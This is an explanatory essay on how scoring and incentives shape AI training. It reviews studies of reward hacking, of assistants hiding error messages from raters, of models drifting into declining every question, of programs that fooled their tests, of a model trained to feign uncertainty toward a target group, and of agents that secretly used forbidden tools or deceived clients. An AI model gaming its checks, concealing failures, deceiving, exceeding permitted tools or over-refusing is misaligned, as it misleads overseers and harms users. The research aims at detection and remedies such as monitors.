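Assigning a value of zero to declining works for a quiz, where an unanswered question harms nobody, but it works badly for many pipelines. If a defective part skips inspection and goes to a customer, the customer still suffers a loss, which a score of zero leaves out.

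### Effort follows the measured task

A stage also divides its effort between work that affects its score and work that doesn't. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* how pay influences that division. In one of their examples, a school system pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

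In the model, a worker's time has a cost that rises with the total, so more time on one task makes time for another more expensive. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 perfectly and task 2 not at all. If the worker does some of both, the best rate of pay for task 1 is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more work on task 1 and task 2 is worth to the employer. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of task 2 that one more unit of task 1 displaces. If both tasks are worth 10 and each unit of task 1 displaces half a unit of task 2, the best rate for task 1, the measured task, is 5, half of what the work is worth. If the displacement is one for one, the best rate is zero. Measurement errors lower a positive rate further. But if the two tasks support each other, so that C₁₂ is negative, the employer should pay more for task 1 than it is worth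 by itself.

In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a builder renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of that care. They assume that the builder is willing to work up to a point without a bonus and doesn't mind how the time is divided, so the owner can offer a fixed price and ask for a sensible mix of speed and care. Any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends every hour on speed. The best contract in this model therefore has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

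That result depends on the builder doing some careful work without extra pay. The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Electronics firms tended to use salaried sales staff rather than independent agents where they found individual sales hard to measure. For home renovation, Holmstrom and Milgrom concede another explanation: owners often change the design midway, which would void a deadline clause.

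A pipeline stage is measured on its results for checked items, but not on how well it handles diverted ones. A strong reward for the local score therefore draws effort away from diverted items and makes it worthwhile to get better at predicting which items will fail. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks and give the other the remaining tasks, with weaker incentives. By that logic, the pay of whoever decides what gets checked should not depend heavily on the results.

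Wang and Huang (2026) apply the theory to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that an answer has many qualities, that the evaluation rewards only some of them, and that the system's effort depends on a mixture of the evaluation's weights and the designer's true priorities. They prove that the unrewarded qualities then get no more effort than they should, and usually less. For example, suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation rewards only one, and the evaluation and the true priorities count equally in the mixture. The rewarded quality then has twice the weight of the other. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the rewarded quality gets 80% of the effort instead of 50%.

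Wang and Huang overstate their result when they conclude that reward hacking is inevitable however designers train the system. They assume, rather than prove, that the system responds to the score, and they allow the response to be arbitrarily weak, in which case the distortion can be negligible. They also assume that the evaluation scores some qualities separately and ignores the others. Their proof would not apply to a single measure of the final outcome that reflected all the qualities in their proper proportions. Such a measure is possible, though hard to build in practice.

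### What silence reveals

A person who reads a score can react to what is missing from it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows customers a chart on which one model has the lower lifetime cost. A careful customer may wonder what other charts the salesman has.

In the simplest version of this problem, a seller gains nothing by hiding a product's quality. Suppose the seller knows the quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and can prove it at no cost. The buyer knows the seller has this proof. If the buyer treated silence as average quality, or 50, every seller above 50 would show the proof. The silent sellers would then average 25, so those above 25 would show it too. This repeats until the buyer takes silence to mean a quality of zero. Economists call this *unravelling*. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed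 Data*, credits the result to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

The argument fails when the buyer is unsure whether any proof exists, as Dye showed in 1985. Suppose the seller has proof with probability q and otherwise has nothing to show. Sellers with proof hide it if their quality is below some threshold x. At the threshold, showing the proof and staying silent must be equally good, so x must equal the average quality of everyone who is silent:

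x = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (x/100) × (x/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × (x/100)].

The solution is x = 100 × s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − q. If 75% of sellers have proof, those with a quality below 33 hide it. If 99% have proof, those below 9 still hide it. The buyer can't tell them from sellers who have no proof, so those honest sellers suffer from the buyer's suspicion.

Gao extends this to large data sets from which the sender can drop any results. Suppose a good drug helps 80% of patients and a mediocre one helps 50%. A company with 1,000 patients on the mediocre drug has 500 successes and 500 failures. If it drops 375 failures, it can show 500 successes among 625 patients, the same result an honest company would show after testing a good drug on 625 patients. A regulator will notice the gap if it knows that 1,000 patients took part. Otherwise, it can only discount every set of 625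 results, including those from honest companies.

In Gao's model, senders can't mislead a receiver who knows how much data they have. When the receiver is unsure of the amount, senders with a lot of unfavourable data gain at the expense of honest senders with little data or good results. Readers of Chatbot Arena were in a similar position to the unsure receiver when they didn't know how many variants a company had tested privately.

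For a pipeline, this suggests publishing the number of incoming items beside the score. Readers then know how many items exist, but they must still draw the right conclusion from the missing ones. In the laboratory games in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders showed favourable information and withheld the rest. They chose how much to withhold based on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their decisions. Publishing the number may therefore do little for occasional readers and more for an auditor who regularly learns what the missing items contained.

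Unlike the seller, who hides a known result, a gate often withholds an item before anyone has examined it. The only way to prove that the item was sound is to send it to the check.

### Decision rules that leave no reason to withhold

The designer of a decision rule can try to make withholding pointless. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) study this in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, for applicants who can leave out parts of their files. They call a classifier *truthful* if no applicant can get a better decision by leaving something out. Formally, if x is a complete file and x′ is the same file with parts missing, the rule f must satisfy f(x) ≥ f(x′).

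Rejecting every incomplete file solves the problem if everyone has all the required information. The problem is harder when some people honestly lack part of it. American colleges accept either of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. An applicant who sends only a high ACT score may have done badly on the SAT or never taken it. If a college accepts the high ACT score alone, it must also accept the same score with a low SAT score, because otherwise applicants would leave out the SAT score.

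Suppose 100 applicants took only the ACT and scored high, and 70 of them would do well at the college. Another 150 have a high ACT score and a low SAT score, and 45 of them would do well. If nobody hid anything, the college would accept the 100 and reject the 150, making 30 + 45 = 75 mistakes. But under that rule the 150 would hide their SAT scores and be accepted too, so the college would make 135 mistakes. A truthful rule can't accept the 100 and reject the 150. It can accept both groups, with 135 mistakes, reject both, with 115, or accept only the 150, which is worse than either. The best truthful rule therefore rejects everyone, including 70 good applicants who hid nothing.

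Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier consists of one or more tests. Each test uses a fixed set of information and rejects anyone who lacks part of it, and each applicant gets their best result among the tests. They also adapt logistic regression, a standard statistical method, so that no piece of information has a negative value or weight, which means that reporting more can never lower an applicant's score.

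Counting diverted items as failures applies the same principle to a stage's local score. But the rule also discourages the stage from setting aside items that need a specialist. The researchers also assume that past applicants reported truthfully in the data used to train the classifier, but a pipeline that has rewarded withholding for years may have no such data.

### Training on what a rater can see

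Lang and colleagues put numbers on their example of an assistant that can keep error messages out of the log a rater sees. The assistant installs a driver and may then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. The outcomes have these true values:

- Installing the driver and stopping is worth 1.
- Installing CUDA as well is worth 11.
- Trying to install CUDA and failing openly is worth −4.
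- Failing and hiding the error message is worth −4 − r, where r is how much the user minds the concealment.

If the log records the driver and nothing else, the assistant either stopped there or hid a failure. Let h be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure. The rater values this log at (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r), or 1 − h(5 + r). An admitted failure gets −4, so hiding a failure is rated higher than admitting it whenever h is below 5/(5 + r).

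With r = 5, the critical level of suspicion is 50%. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the three sensible strategies compare as follows.

| Strategy | True average value | Value to a rater with 20% suspicion | Value to a rater with 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 1 | 5 | 3 |

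Training on the trusting rater's feedback favours hiding errors, while training on the suspicious rater's feedback favours showing them. To the trusting rater, hiding errors appears to be worth 5, but it is actually worth 1. As in disclosure theory, the result depends on what the observer infers when nothing is reported.

More suspicion does not always help. If CUDA installs successfully only 20% of the time, an open attempt is worth −1 on average, so the assistant should install the driver and stop. But stopping leaves a quiet log, which a rater with 60% suspicion values at −5. Training then favours the open attempt, which leaves the user 2 points worse off than stopping. A rater with less than 50% suspicion would instead reward hidden errors. No level of suspicion leads training to the right choice here, because the rater cannot tell from a quiet log whether the assistant stopped or hid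 a failure.

Lang and colleagues name the two faults and define them by comparing the trained policy with the policy that is truly best. In *deceptive inflation*, the trained policy makes the rater overestimate its results by more on average than the best policy does, and looks better as a result. In *overjustification*, it makes the rater underestimate its results by less than the best policy does, but achieves less. For example, an assistant might try to prove that it did the work by filling the log with details the user doesn't want.

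Their theorem shows that a suboptimal trained policy must have at least one of these faults, provided that the truly best policy is not among those the rater scores highest. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, apparent value minus true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The trained policy looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. Its overestimate must therefore be larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate smaller, which is overjustification, or both.

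The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It also assumes that the rater forms an expectation of the total value and usually prefers the option with the higher one, with random errors that become rarer as the difference grows. Comparisons must be unlimited, and training must find the policy that scores best on them. Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't reason this way, but expect less rational raters to cause problems at least as bad. That seems plausible for careless raters, though the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem also assumes that the rater doesn't know which policy produced the log. If an ideal reasoner knew the policy and how the environment worked, they would judge the policy's average value correctly, and the problem would disappear.

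The researchers also tested whether training could correct for the rater's limited view. They simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly and built those beliefs into the training. In three of four cases, this produced the truly best policy when ordinary training had not, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices could not show how to value the two separately.

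### When learners don't follow the incentives

These calculations identify the strategies that a score rewards, but a learner may never try them, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. The simulations by Lang and colleagues avoid this problem because the assistant has only a handful of possible actions. Experiments are needed to find out whether larger models discover such strategies.

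A learner can also divert far more items than would maximise its score. Che and colleagues studied training that gives +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If a model answers everything, gets 30% right and loses 4.5 points per error, it averages −2.85 points per question. Its best strategy is to answer only questions it has at least an 82% chance of getting right. Declining everything also raises the average, to zero, and they prove that under certain conditions training drifts towards declining everything instead.

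This happens because the learning signal weakens as answers become rarer. If the model answers with probability a, the signal that changes this probability is proportional to a × (1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% and about 0.01 when a is 1%. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, but its pull back towards answering contains the same factor and fades at the same rate. The average reward still rises towards zero, so the training curve seems to show progress.

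The drift happens only if answering every question loses points on average, the model can decline to answer during training, and its decisions on different questions share part of the same mechanism. Losses on hard questions can then make the model less likely to answer easy ones.

Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on questions chosen to meet these conditions and tested it on 500 separate questions of a kind it handled well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering the test questions fell from 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. Both models belong to one family and answered short factual questions,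 so other models or tasks may show a faster or slower decline.

The training method can also change the effective penalty for an error. A common method compares several attempts at the same question and rescales their rewards by how much those rewards vary. When only one attempt in a group gives an answer, that answer gets the same weight after rescaling whether an error loses 1 point or 9. Che and colleagues show that the threshold then becomes 50%, whatever λ the designer chose.

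Zhang and colleagues also found little response when they varied the reward for declining. They retrained three models with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for declining, while a right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. A model that followed the incentives would answer only when its chance of being right was at least 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively, so it should answer fewer questions as the reward for declining rises. On three sets of questions, the share answered changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, it rose instead, from 38% with a reward of −0.5 to 46% with a reward of +0.5.

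## Experiments with trained models that escape their own scoring

The oldest evidence that programs can get around their own scoring comes from digital evolution, in which software copies programs, varies them at random and keeps those that do best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field, including several in which programs escaped a test.

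In one experiment, Charles Ofria studied how digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, cope with harmful mutations. He wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

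Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors then replicated faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This check covered each organism's normal life, whereas the earlier tests had examined each mutant briefly and in isolation.

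Other anecdotes concern GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving it and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because nothing in it was out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program full marks. When researchers limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping did not count towards the limit.

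None of these programs could have had a motive, so the anecdotes support the behavioural definition of gaming. They can't show how common gaming is, because the organisers chose the best stories from 90 submissions.

### The same score with a different training method

A learner can also raise its score by changing the data it receives. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself causes. For example, a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts readers' clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Driving readers away is a form of diversion, because they no longer produce clicks that could lower the recommender's score.

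In two small tests, a learner could either do its task properly or make its future task easier. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The learner accepts a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

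| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is acting on the incentive to protect later rewards, which the researchers meant to remove.

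Ordinary training almost never led to this behaviour in either test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, although the reward had not changed. A learner that has made its own conditions easier scores well when the learners are compared, so the method copies it.

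Like population-based training, Q-learning failed. This standard method, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeats its last move, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. This makes cooperation look better than it is in any single round.

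In a simulated news service, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers sooner. Typically, only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so the result concerns only the difference between training methods. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it.

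Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits another learner. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation, so a remedy that passes a simple test may fail in a slightly richer setting.

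### Answers that overrun the limit

Language models that write out their reasoning can escape scoring by writing too much. When developers train such a model on mathematics, the software typically has it generate several answers to each question and gives each answer 1 point for a correct result and 0 otherwise. The software also limits the length of each answer in tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. An answer that is cut off at the limit before giving a result scores 0, even if its reasoning was sound. Some developers consider this unfair and leave truncated answers out of the training update, which they call masking or overlong filtering. But with masking, an answer heading for a wrong result also goes unpenalized if it reaches the limit.

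*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three rules. Under each rule, the software subtracts the group's average reward from an answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. A positive result makes similar answers more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose 6 of 16 answers to one question are right, 4 are wrong and 6 are truncated.

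| Rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | Truncated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Partial masking: truncated answers count in the average but not in the update | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Full masking: truncated answers count in neither | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |

Without masking, overrunning is as bad as being wrong. With full masking, finishing an answer gives a positive result on average only if its chance of being right is above 60%, the average for finished answers. Below that, overrunning is better. This is the earlier rule for when diverting an item helps, applied to each question separately. With partial masking, the threshold falls to 37.5% because the average counts truncated answers as failures.

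He and colleagues tested the rules on a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. With full masking, accuracy on finished answers kept rising, but accuracy on all answers fell and the share of truncated answers grew steadily. They wrote that this "appears to be a form of reward hacking". Partial masking gave results between those of full masking and no masking.

The three measures are linked. For any question,

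accuracy on all answers = share finished × accuracy on finished answers.

A model can therefore improve by finishing more answers or by getting more of the finished ones right. In a run without masking, about 40% of answers were truncated at first. Over the first 100 steps, accuracy on all answers rose because far more of them finished, while accuracy on finished answers fell sharply. The newly finished answers may have been to harder questions, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model's reasoning got worse.

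Full masking could produce its pattern even if the model does not avoid scoring by selectively overrunning on answers that are going wrong. Suppose half the questions are easy, with answers of 5,000 tokens that are right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with answers of 8,000 tokens that are right 40% of the time. All the answers fit within the limit, the hard ones only just, so accuracy is 65%. If masking removes the pressure to be brief and every answer grows by a fifth, the hard ones exceed the limit and half of all answers are truncated. Accuracy on finished answers rises to 90%, while accuracy on all answers falls to 45%.

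A further test with a 32K limit, which few answers exceed, supports the view that the higher accuracy on finished answers came from selection. All three rules led to the same accuracy at that limit, so full masking had not made the model better at mathematics. The test doesn't show whether the model overran on doubtful attempts or wrote more on every question. He et al. suggest that progress also stalled because fewer answers were left to learn from as more overran. They decided against masking.

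Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) disagree in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages with rising limits on answer length and compared masking with no masking at each stage. Masking clearly helped at 8K tokens, where about 30% of answers overran at the start. It helped less at 16K, made almost no difference at 24K and hurt at 32K. After the 32K stage, the model trained without masking scored 71.4% on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 70.2% with masking, and 48.0% against 45.1% on a set of programming tasks. The AIME gap of 1.2 points could be chance, because each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, but the unmasked model was ahead on all four tests. It stayed ahead when both models could write up to 64K tokens, so its advantage did not come only from fitting more answers within the limit.

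*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* argues that at a short limit, many truncated answers are sound and penalising them adds noise, while at a long limit the penalty teaches the model useful brevity. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why He and colleagues found no benefit from masking at 8K. The two teams used different starting models and questions, and the questions in the 8K stage of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* were relatively easy. The paper also doesn't make clear whether it used partial or full masking, which behaved differently in the Skywork experiments.

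*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that masking brought substantial gains at a length limit of 8K but much smaller ones at 20K. Masking made answers longer at 20K but shorter at 8K, which is the opposite of what avoidance would produce. At 20K, many of the truncated answers repeated themselves endlessly, so masking mostly removed useless answers. At 8K, it removed more answers that were long but still making sense. When the models being trained had already learned to follow instructions, endless repetition made up a growing share of the overlong answers. Masking reduced that share and kept it low.

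In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that more masking on programming tasks made answer length grow faster and end up closer to the length limit. Masking only 30% of the eligible answers made length grow about as fast as masking every truncated answer. Masking everything made accuracy peak early and then fall rapidly.

Their remedy, conditional masking, exempts a truncated answer from the penalty only if it is not already wrong, its last 128 tokens do not repeat the 128 before them, and a random draw selects it. The repetition rule stops a model from escaping the penalty by padding its answer with repeated text, and the random draw means that exceeding the limit no longer reliably avoids a penalty. With conditional masking, training was steadier and ended at a higher accuracy. In the full method, which also changes other settings, a 1.7-billion-parameter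 model trained with a 4K limit solved 23.3% of test problems, against 20.4% for the best alternative. With 8K tokens available in the test, the gap widened to 24.0% against 20.4%, so at least some of the extra length was useful reasoning.

| Study | Limit in training | Effect of masking on length | Effect of masking on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 8K | More answers overran with full masking | Up on finished answers, down on all answers, no gain at 32K |
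| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | 8K to 32K | Less concise answers at 32K | Up at 8K, almost level at 24K, down at 32K |
| *Tricks or Traps?* | 8K to 20K | Shorter answers at 8K, longer at 20K | Up at 8K, little gain at 20K |
| Li and colleagues | 8K | Longer answers, nearer the limit | Early peak and rapid fall with full masking, steadier with conditional masking |

None of the four studies establishes that a model learned to exceed the length limit when it was likely to be wrong. The study by He and colleagues comes closest, because it separates accuracy on finished answers from accuracy on all answers, but a general increase in answer length would explain its figures equally well. A direct test would let the truncated answers run to the end and compare them with finished answers to the same question. If the continued answers were wrong more often, and the gap grew during training by more than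 the extra length could explain, learned avoidance of scoring would be the better explanation.

### Penalties for errors, abstentions and overruns

Developers can penalise overlong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) does this with a method called Reinforced Hesitation, which uses the earlier rule of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. In its experiments with logic puzzles, an answer that exceeds 4,096 tokens or breaks the required format scores −λ/2, which is better than the score for a wrong answer but worse than the score for declining.

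The researchers trained a separate model for each value of λ. A 4-billion-parameter model gave these results on hard mathematics problems. The declined share for λ = 1 and the share of right answers for λ = 10 are derived from the other figures.

| λ | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on answered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | about 93% |
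| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 removed more errors, but it also removed about three right answers for each error, a tradeoff that the last column alone does not show. That tradeoff is sensible if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

Training with high penalties was less orderly. On the logic puzzles, with λ at 10, a 1.7-billion-parameter model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only about 10% by step 300, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. With λ at 20, the model ended up declining everything and scored zero. The model trained at 10 would have earned 0.559 points per puzzle with λ at 20, so the model trained at 20 declined far more than was good for its own score. Training also drifted towards declining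 everything in the experiments by Che and colleagues.

Telling a model about the penalty had little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions with stated penalties of up to 100 points per error. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions, though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The researchers also trained one model on varying penalties stated in the prompt. Its rate of declining changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

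The researchers passed each declined question from the most cautious model to the next, ending with the model that had no penalty for errors. On the mathematics problems, this chain got 90% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem, but 10% of its results were wrong, almost as many as for the model without a penalty. Most of the errors came back because less cautious models were answering the difficult questions that the more cautious ones had declined.

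### A lender that feigns uncertainty

A company can also train a model to report false doubt about people it doesn't want to serve. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid a group of applicants without openly refusing them. Its model labels them "uncertain", and the lender puts them through a long review or asks for burdensome documents until many give up. The regulator sees fewer rejections than if the lender had refused them.

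The researchers built such a model with a training method they call Mirage. Outside the chosen group, the model learns in the usual way. Inside it, training pushes the model's confidence towards an almost even split between the possible answers, with a small advantage ε for the correct one. With C possible answers, the correct one gets a probability of

ε + (1 − ε)/C.

A loan is either repaid or not, so C is 2. With ε at 0.2, the model assigns a probability of 60% to the correct outcome and 40% to the other. Its prediction is still right, but a rule that requires, say, 70% confidence would set the applicant aside.

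In the test on credit data, the target group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. The manipulation changed the model's overall accuracy from 91.7% to 91.8%, and its accuracy within the target group from 93.6% to 93.7%. An audit of accuracy would not reveal the manipulation, because accuracy depends on the model's predictions and not on its confidence. Setting these people aside lets the lender keep refusals off the record. It doesn't improve accuracy, since the model predicts their repayments slightly better than average.

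The proposed defence tests *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 60% confident about 100 cases, about 60 of its predictions should be right. Under Mirage, far more are right, so the model is underconfident. The auditor sorts a set of reference cases into bands by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band. Checking each band reveals more than the average gap over all bands. In the credit test, that average rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but the gap was 11.4 points in the band that contained the target group.

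A lender may not want to reveal its model, and an auditor can't simply trust the confidence figures the lender supplies. The researchers solve this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender first commits to one model so it can't substitute another during the audit. It then proves that this model produced the confidence figures for the reference cases. It also proves that the gap in every band is below a public threshold, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

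The proof took 0.42 seconds per applicant for the credit model, so an audit with 1,000 reference cases would take about seven minutes. For a larger model that estimates age from photographs, the proof required 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image, so 1,000 images would take almost four days.

The audit also needs enough reference cases from the target group, and the auditor may not know in advance which group that is. Detection became less reliable when the reference data contained fewer of these cases. A lender could also use a larger ε, which is harder to detect but makes it harder to separate the target group from other applicants. A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, because models can be badly calibrated by accident. A lender that passes may still treat applicants unfairly after setting them aside for genuine uncertainty. The experiments show that this manipulation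 is feasible, but they provide no evidence that any lender has used it.

### A better stage that harms the whole

One stage's score can rise while the pipeline's results get worse, even when no items are diverted. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, study systems in which one model's output becomes another's input, such as a model that estimates distances for a pedestrian detector. They define a *self-defeating improvement* as an update that improves a model on its own test but makes a later model perform worse, even after engineers retrain the later model to suit the new input. Every model has a fixed test set, so no item escapes a check.

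They divide the later model's error into three parts, any of which can grow when the earlier model improves:

- The new output may contain less of what the later model needs. An image model can get better at separating cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which leaves a later model unable to tell the breeds apart.
- The later model may be too simple to use the better output. In one illustration, the earlier model places points on a plane more accurately, but a straight line can no longer separate the two classes.
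- The later model may have too little data to learn from the new output. In another illustration, it has only six examples, which were enough for the old output but not for the more complex pattern in the new one.

When a later model uses two earlier ones, improving one of them can also reduce the variety in what they provide. If an update makes the two models identical, the later model loses the extra information that the weaker version supplied. Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a more realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in images from paired cameras.

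To solve this problem, engineers have to retest the later models after each update and judge the update by those results as well. Checking more items would not help, because the tests already cover all of them. If coverage has fallen while the local score has risen, engineers also need to find out what happened to the missing items before they can tell which problem they have.

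## Experiments with AI agents that hide failures or skip tests

An AI agent often runs its own tests and writes the report on its own work, so it can influence what its evaluator sees. When the evaluator doesn't see a failure, the agent may have learned that hiding failures increases its reward. It may instead have been unable to do the task or to notice that it had failed. The researchers may also have set a task with a tempting shortcut or no honest solution. The best evidence that an agent has learned to hide failures is a change in its behaviour after training with a reward that doesn't penalise hiding them.

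### A forbidden shortcut that the reward ignored

In their work on agents that mislead evaluators, Li and colleagues study what they call evaluation-side partial observability, in which the evaluator judges mainly the final outcome and not the steps that led to it. They trained three small models on three tasks:

- **Search.** The agent answers factual questions by searching the web, and it must name its sources. It also has a lookup tool that returns the correct answer, but the instructions reserve this tool for internal staff. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right.
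- **Shopping.** The agent buys a product that fits a customer's request. Two forbidden tools make this much easier, and the reward depends only on the product.
- **Role-play.** The agent plays a professional whose private log records a serious mistake or deliberate misconduct, such as leaving a security hole in a client's website. The client, who doesn't know this, asks what went wrong. A reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, rates the reply.

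The reward model in the role-play could read everything, including the private log, but Li and colleagues argue that it may fail to distinguish a frank reply from a plausible evasion. That is a weakness in the reward model's judgement, whereas in the other two tasks the reward did not depend on how the agent got its result.

The table shows each rate before and after training for task success alone.

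| Measure | Gemma 3, 4B | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: runs that used the forbidden tool | 0.2% → 99.7% | 0.9% → 99.9% | 0.1% → 100% |
| Search: runs that used it without disclosing it | 0.1% → 14.6% | 0.1% → 7.4% | 0% → 5.2% |
| Shopping: forbidden calls per run | 5.17 → 1.02 | 1.52 → 1.05 | 1.38 → 1.16 |
| Role-play: deception rate | 88.3% → 93.4% | 80.9% → 76.7% | 69.0% → 30.9% |

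Li and colleagues write that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all three tasks, but their figures clearly support this only for search. In the role-play, deception fell for both Qwen models. The larger one earned a much higher reward after training while deceiving less than half as often, so a higher reward did not require more deception. In the shopping task, forbidden calls became rarer, but there was still about one per run, so almost every purchase may have involved one.

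In the search experiment, the models had the tool from the start but almost never used it until training rewarded correct answers, which is strong evidence that the incentive drove the behavior. The near-100% rates are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, because few workplaces give an agent a tool that simply returns the right answer.

Most of these agents also broke the rule openly. Gemma used the forbidden tool in 99.7% of runs and failed to disclose it in 14.6%, so in about 85% of runs it named the tool as a source. The reward did not depend on the source statement, so training favoured the shortcut but gave the agent no reason to hide it.

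### Adding a monitor

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose adding a monitor, a second model that reads the whole run and looks for deception. The monitor must quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence against it, and explain how the two are connected. A third model, the verifier, rejects the accusation if the quotations are not in the record or do not support it. If the verifier upholds the accusation, the agent's reward goes down and the monitor's goes up. The monitor also keeps learning during training, so it can adapt to new evasions.

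With this arrangement, all three models stopped using the forbidden lookup. They answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it, compared with 16% to 33% before any training. In the shopping task, fully successful purchases without forbidden tools rose from zero to between 67% and 86%. Deception in the role-play fell to between 6% and 9%.

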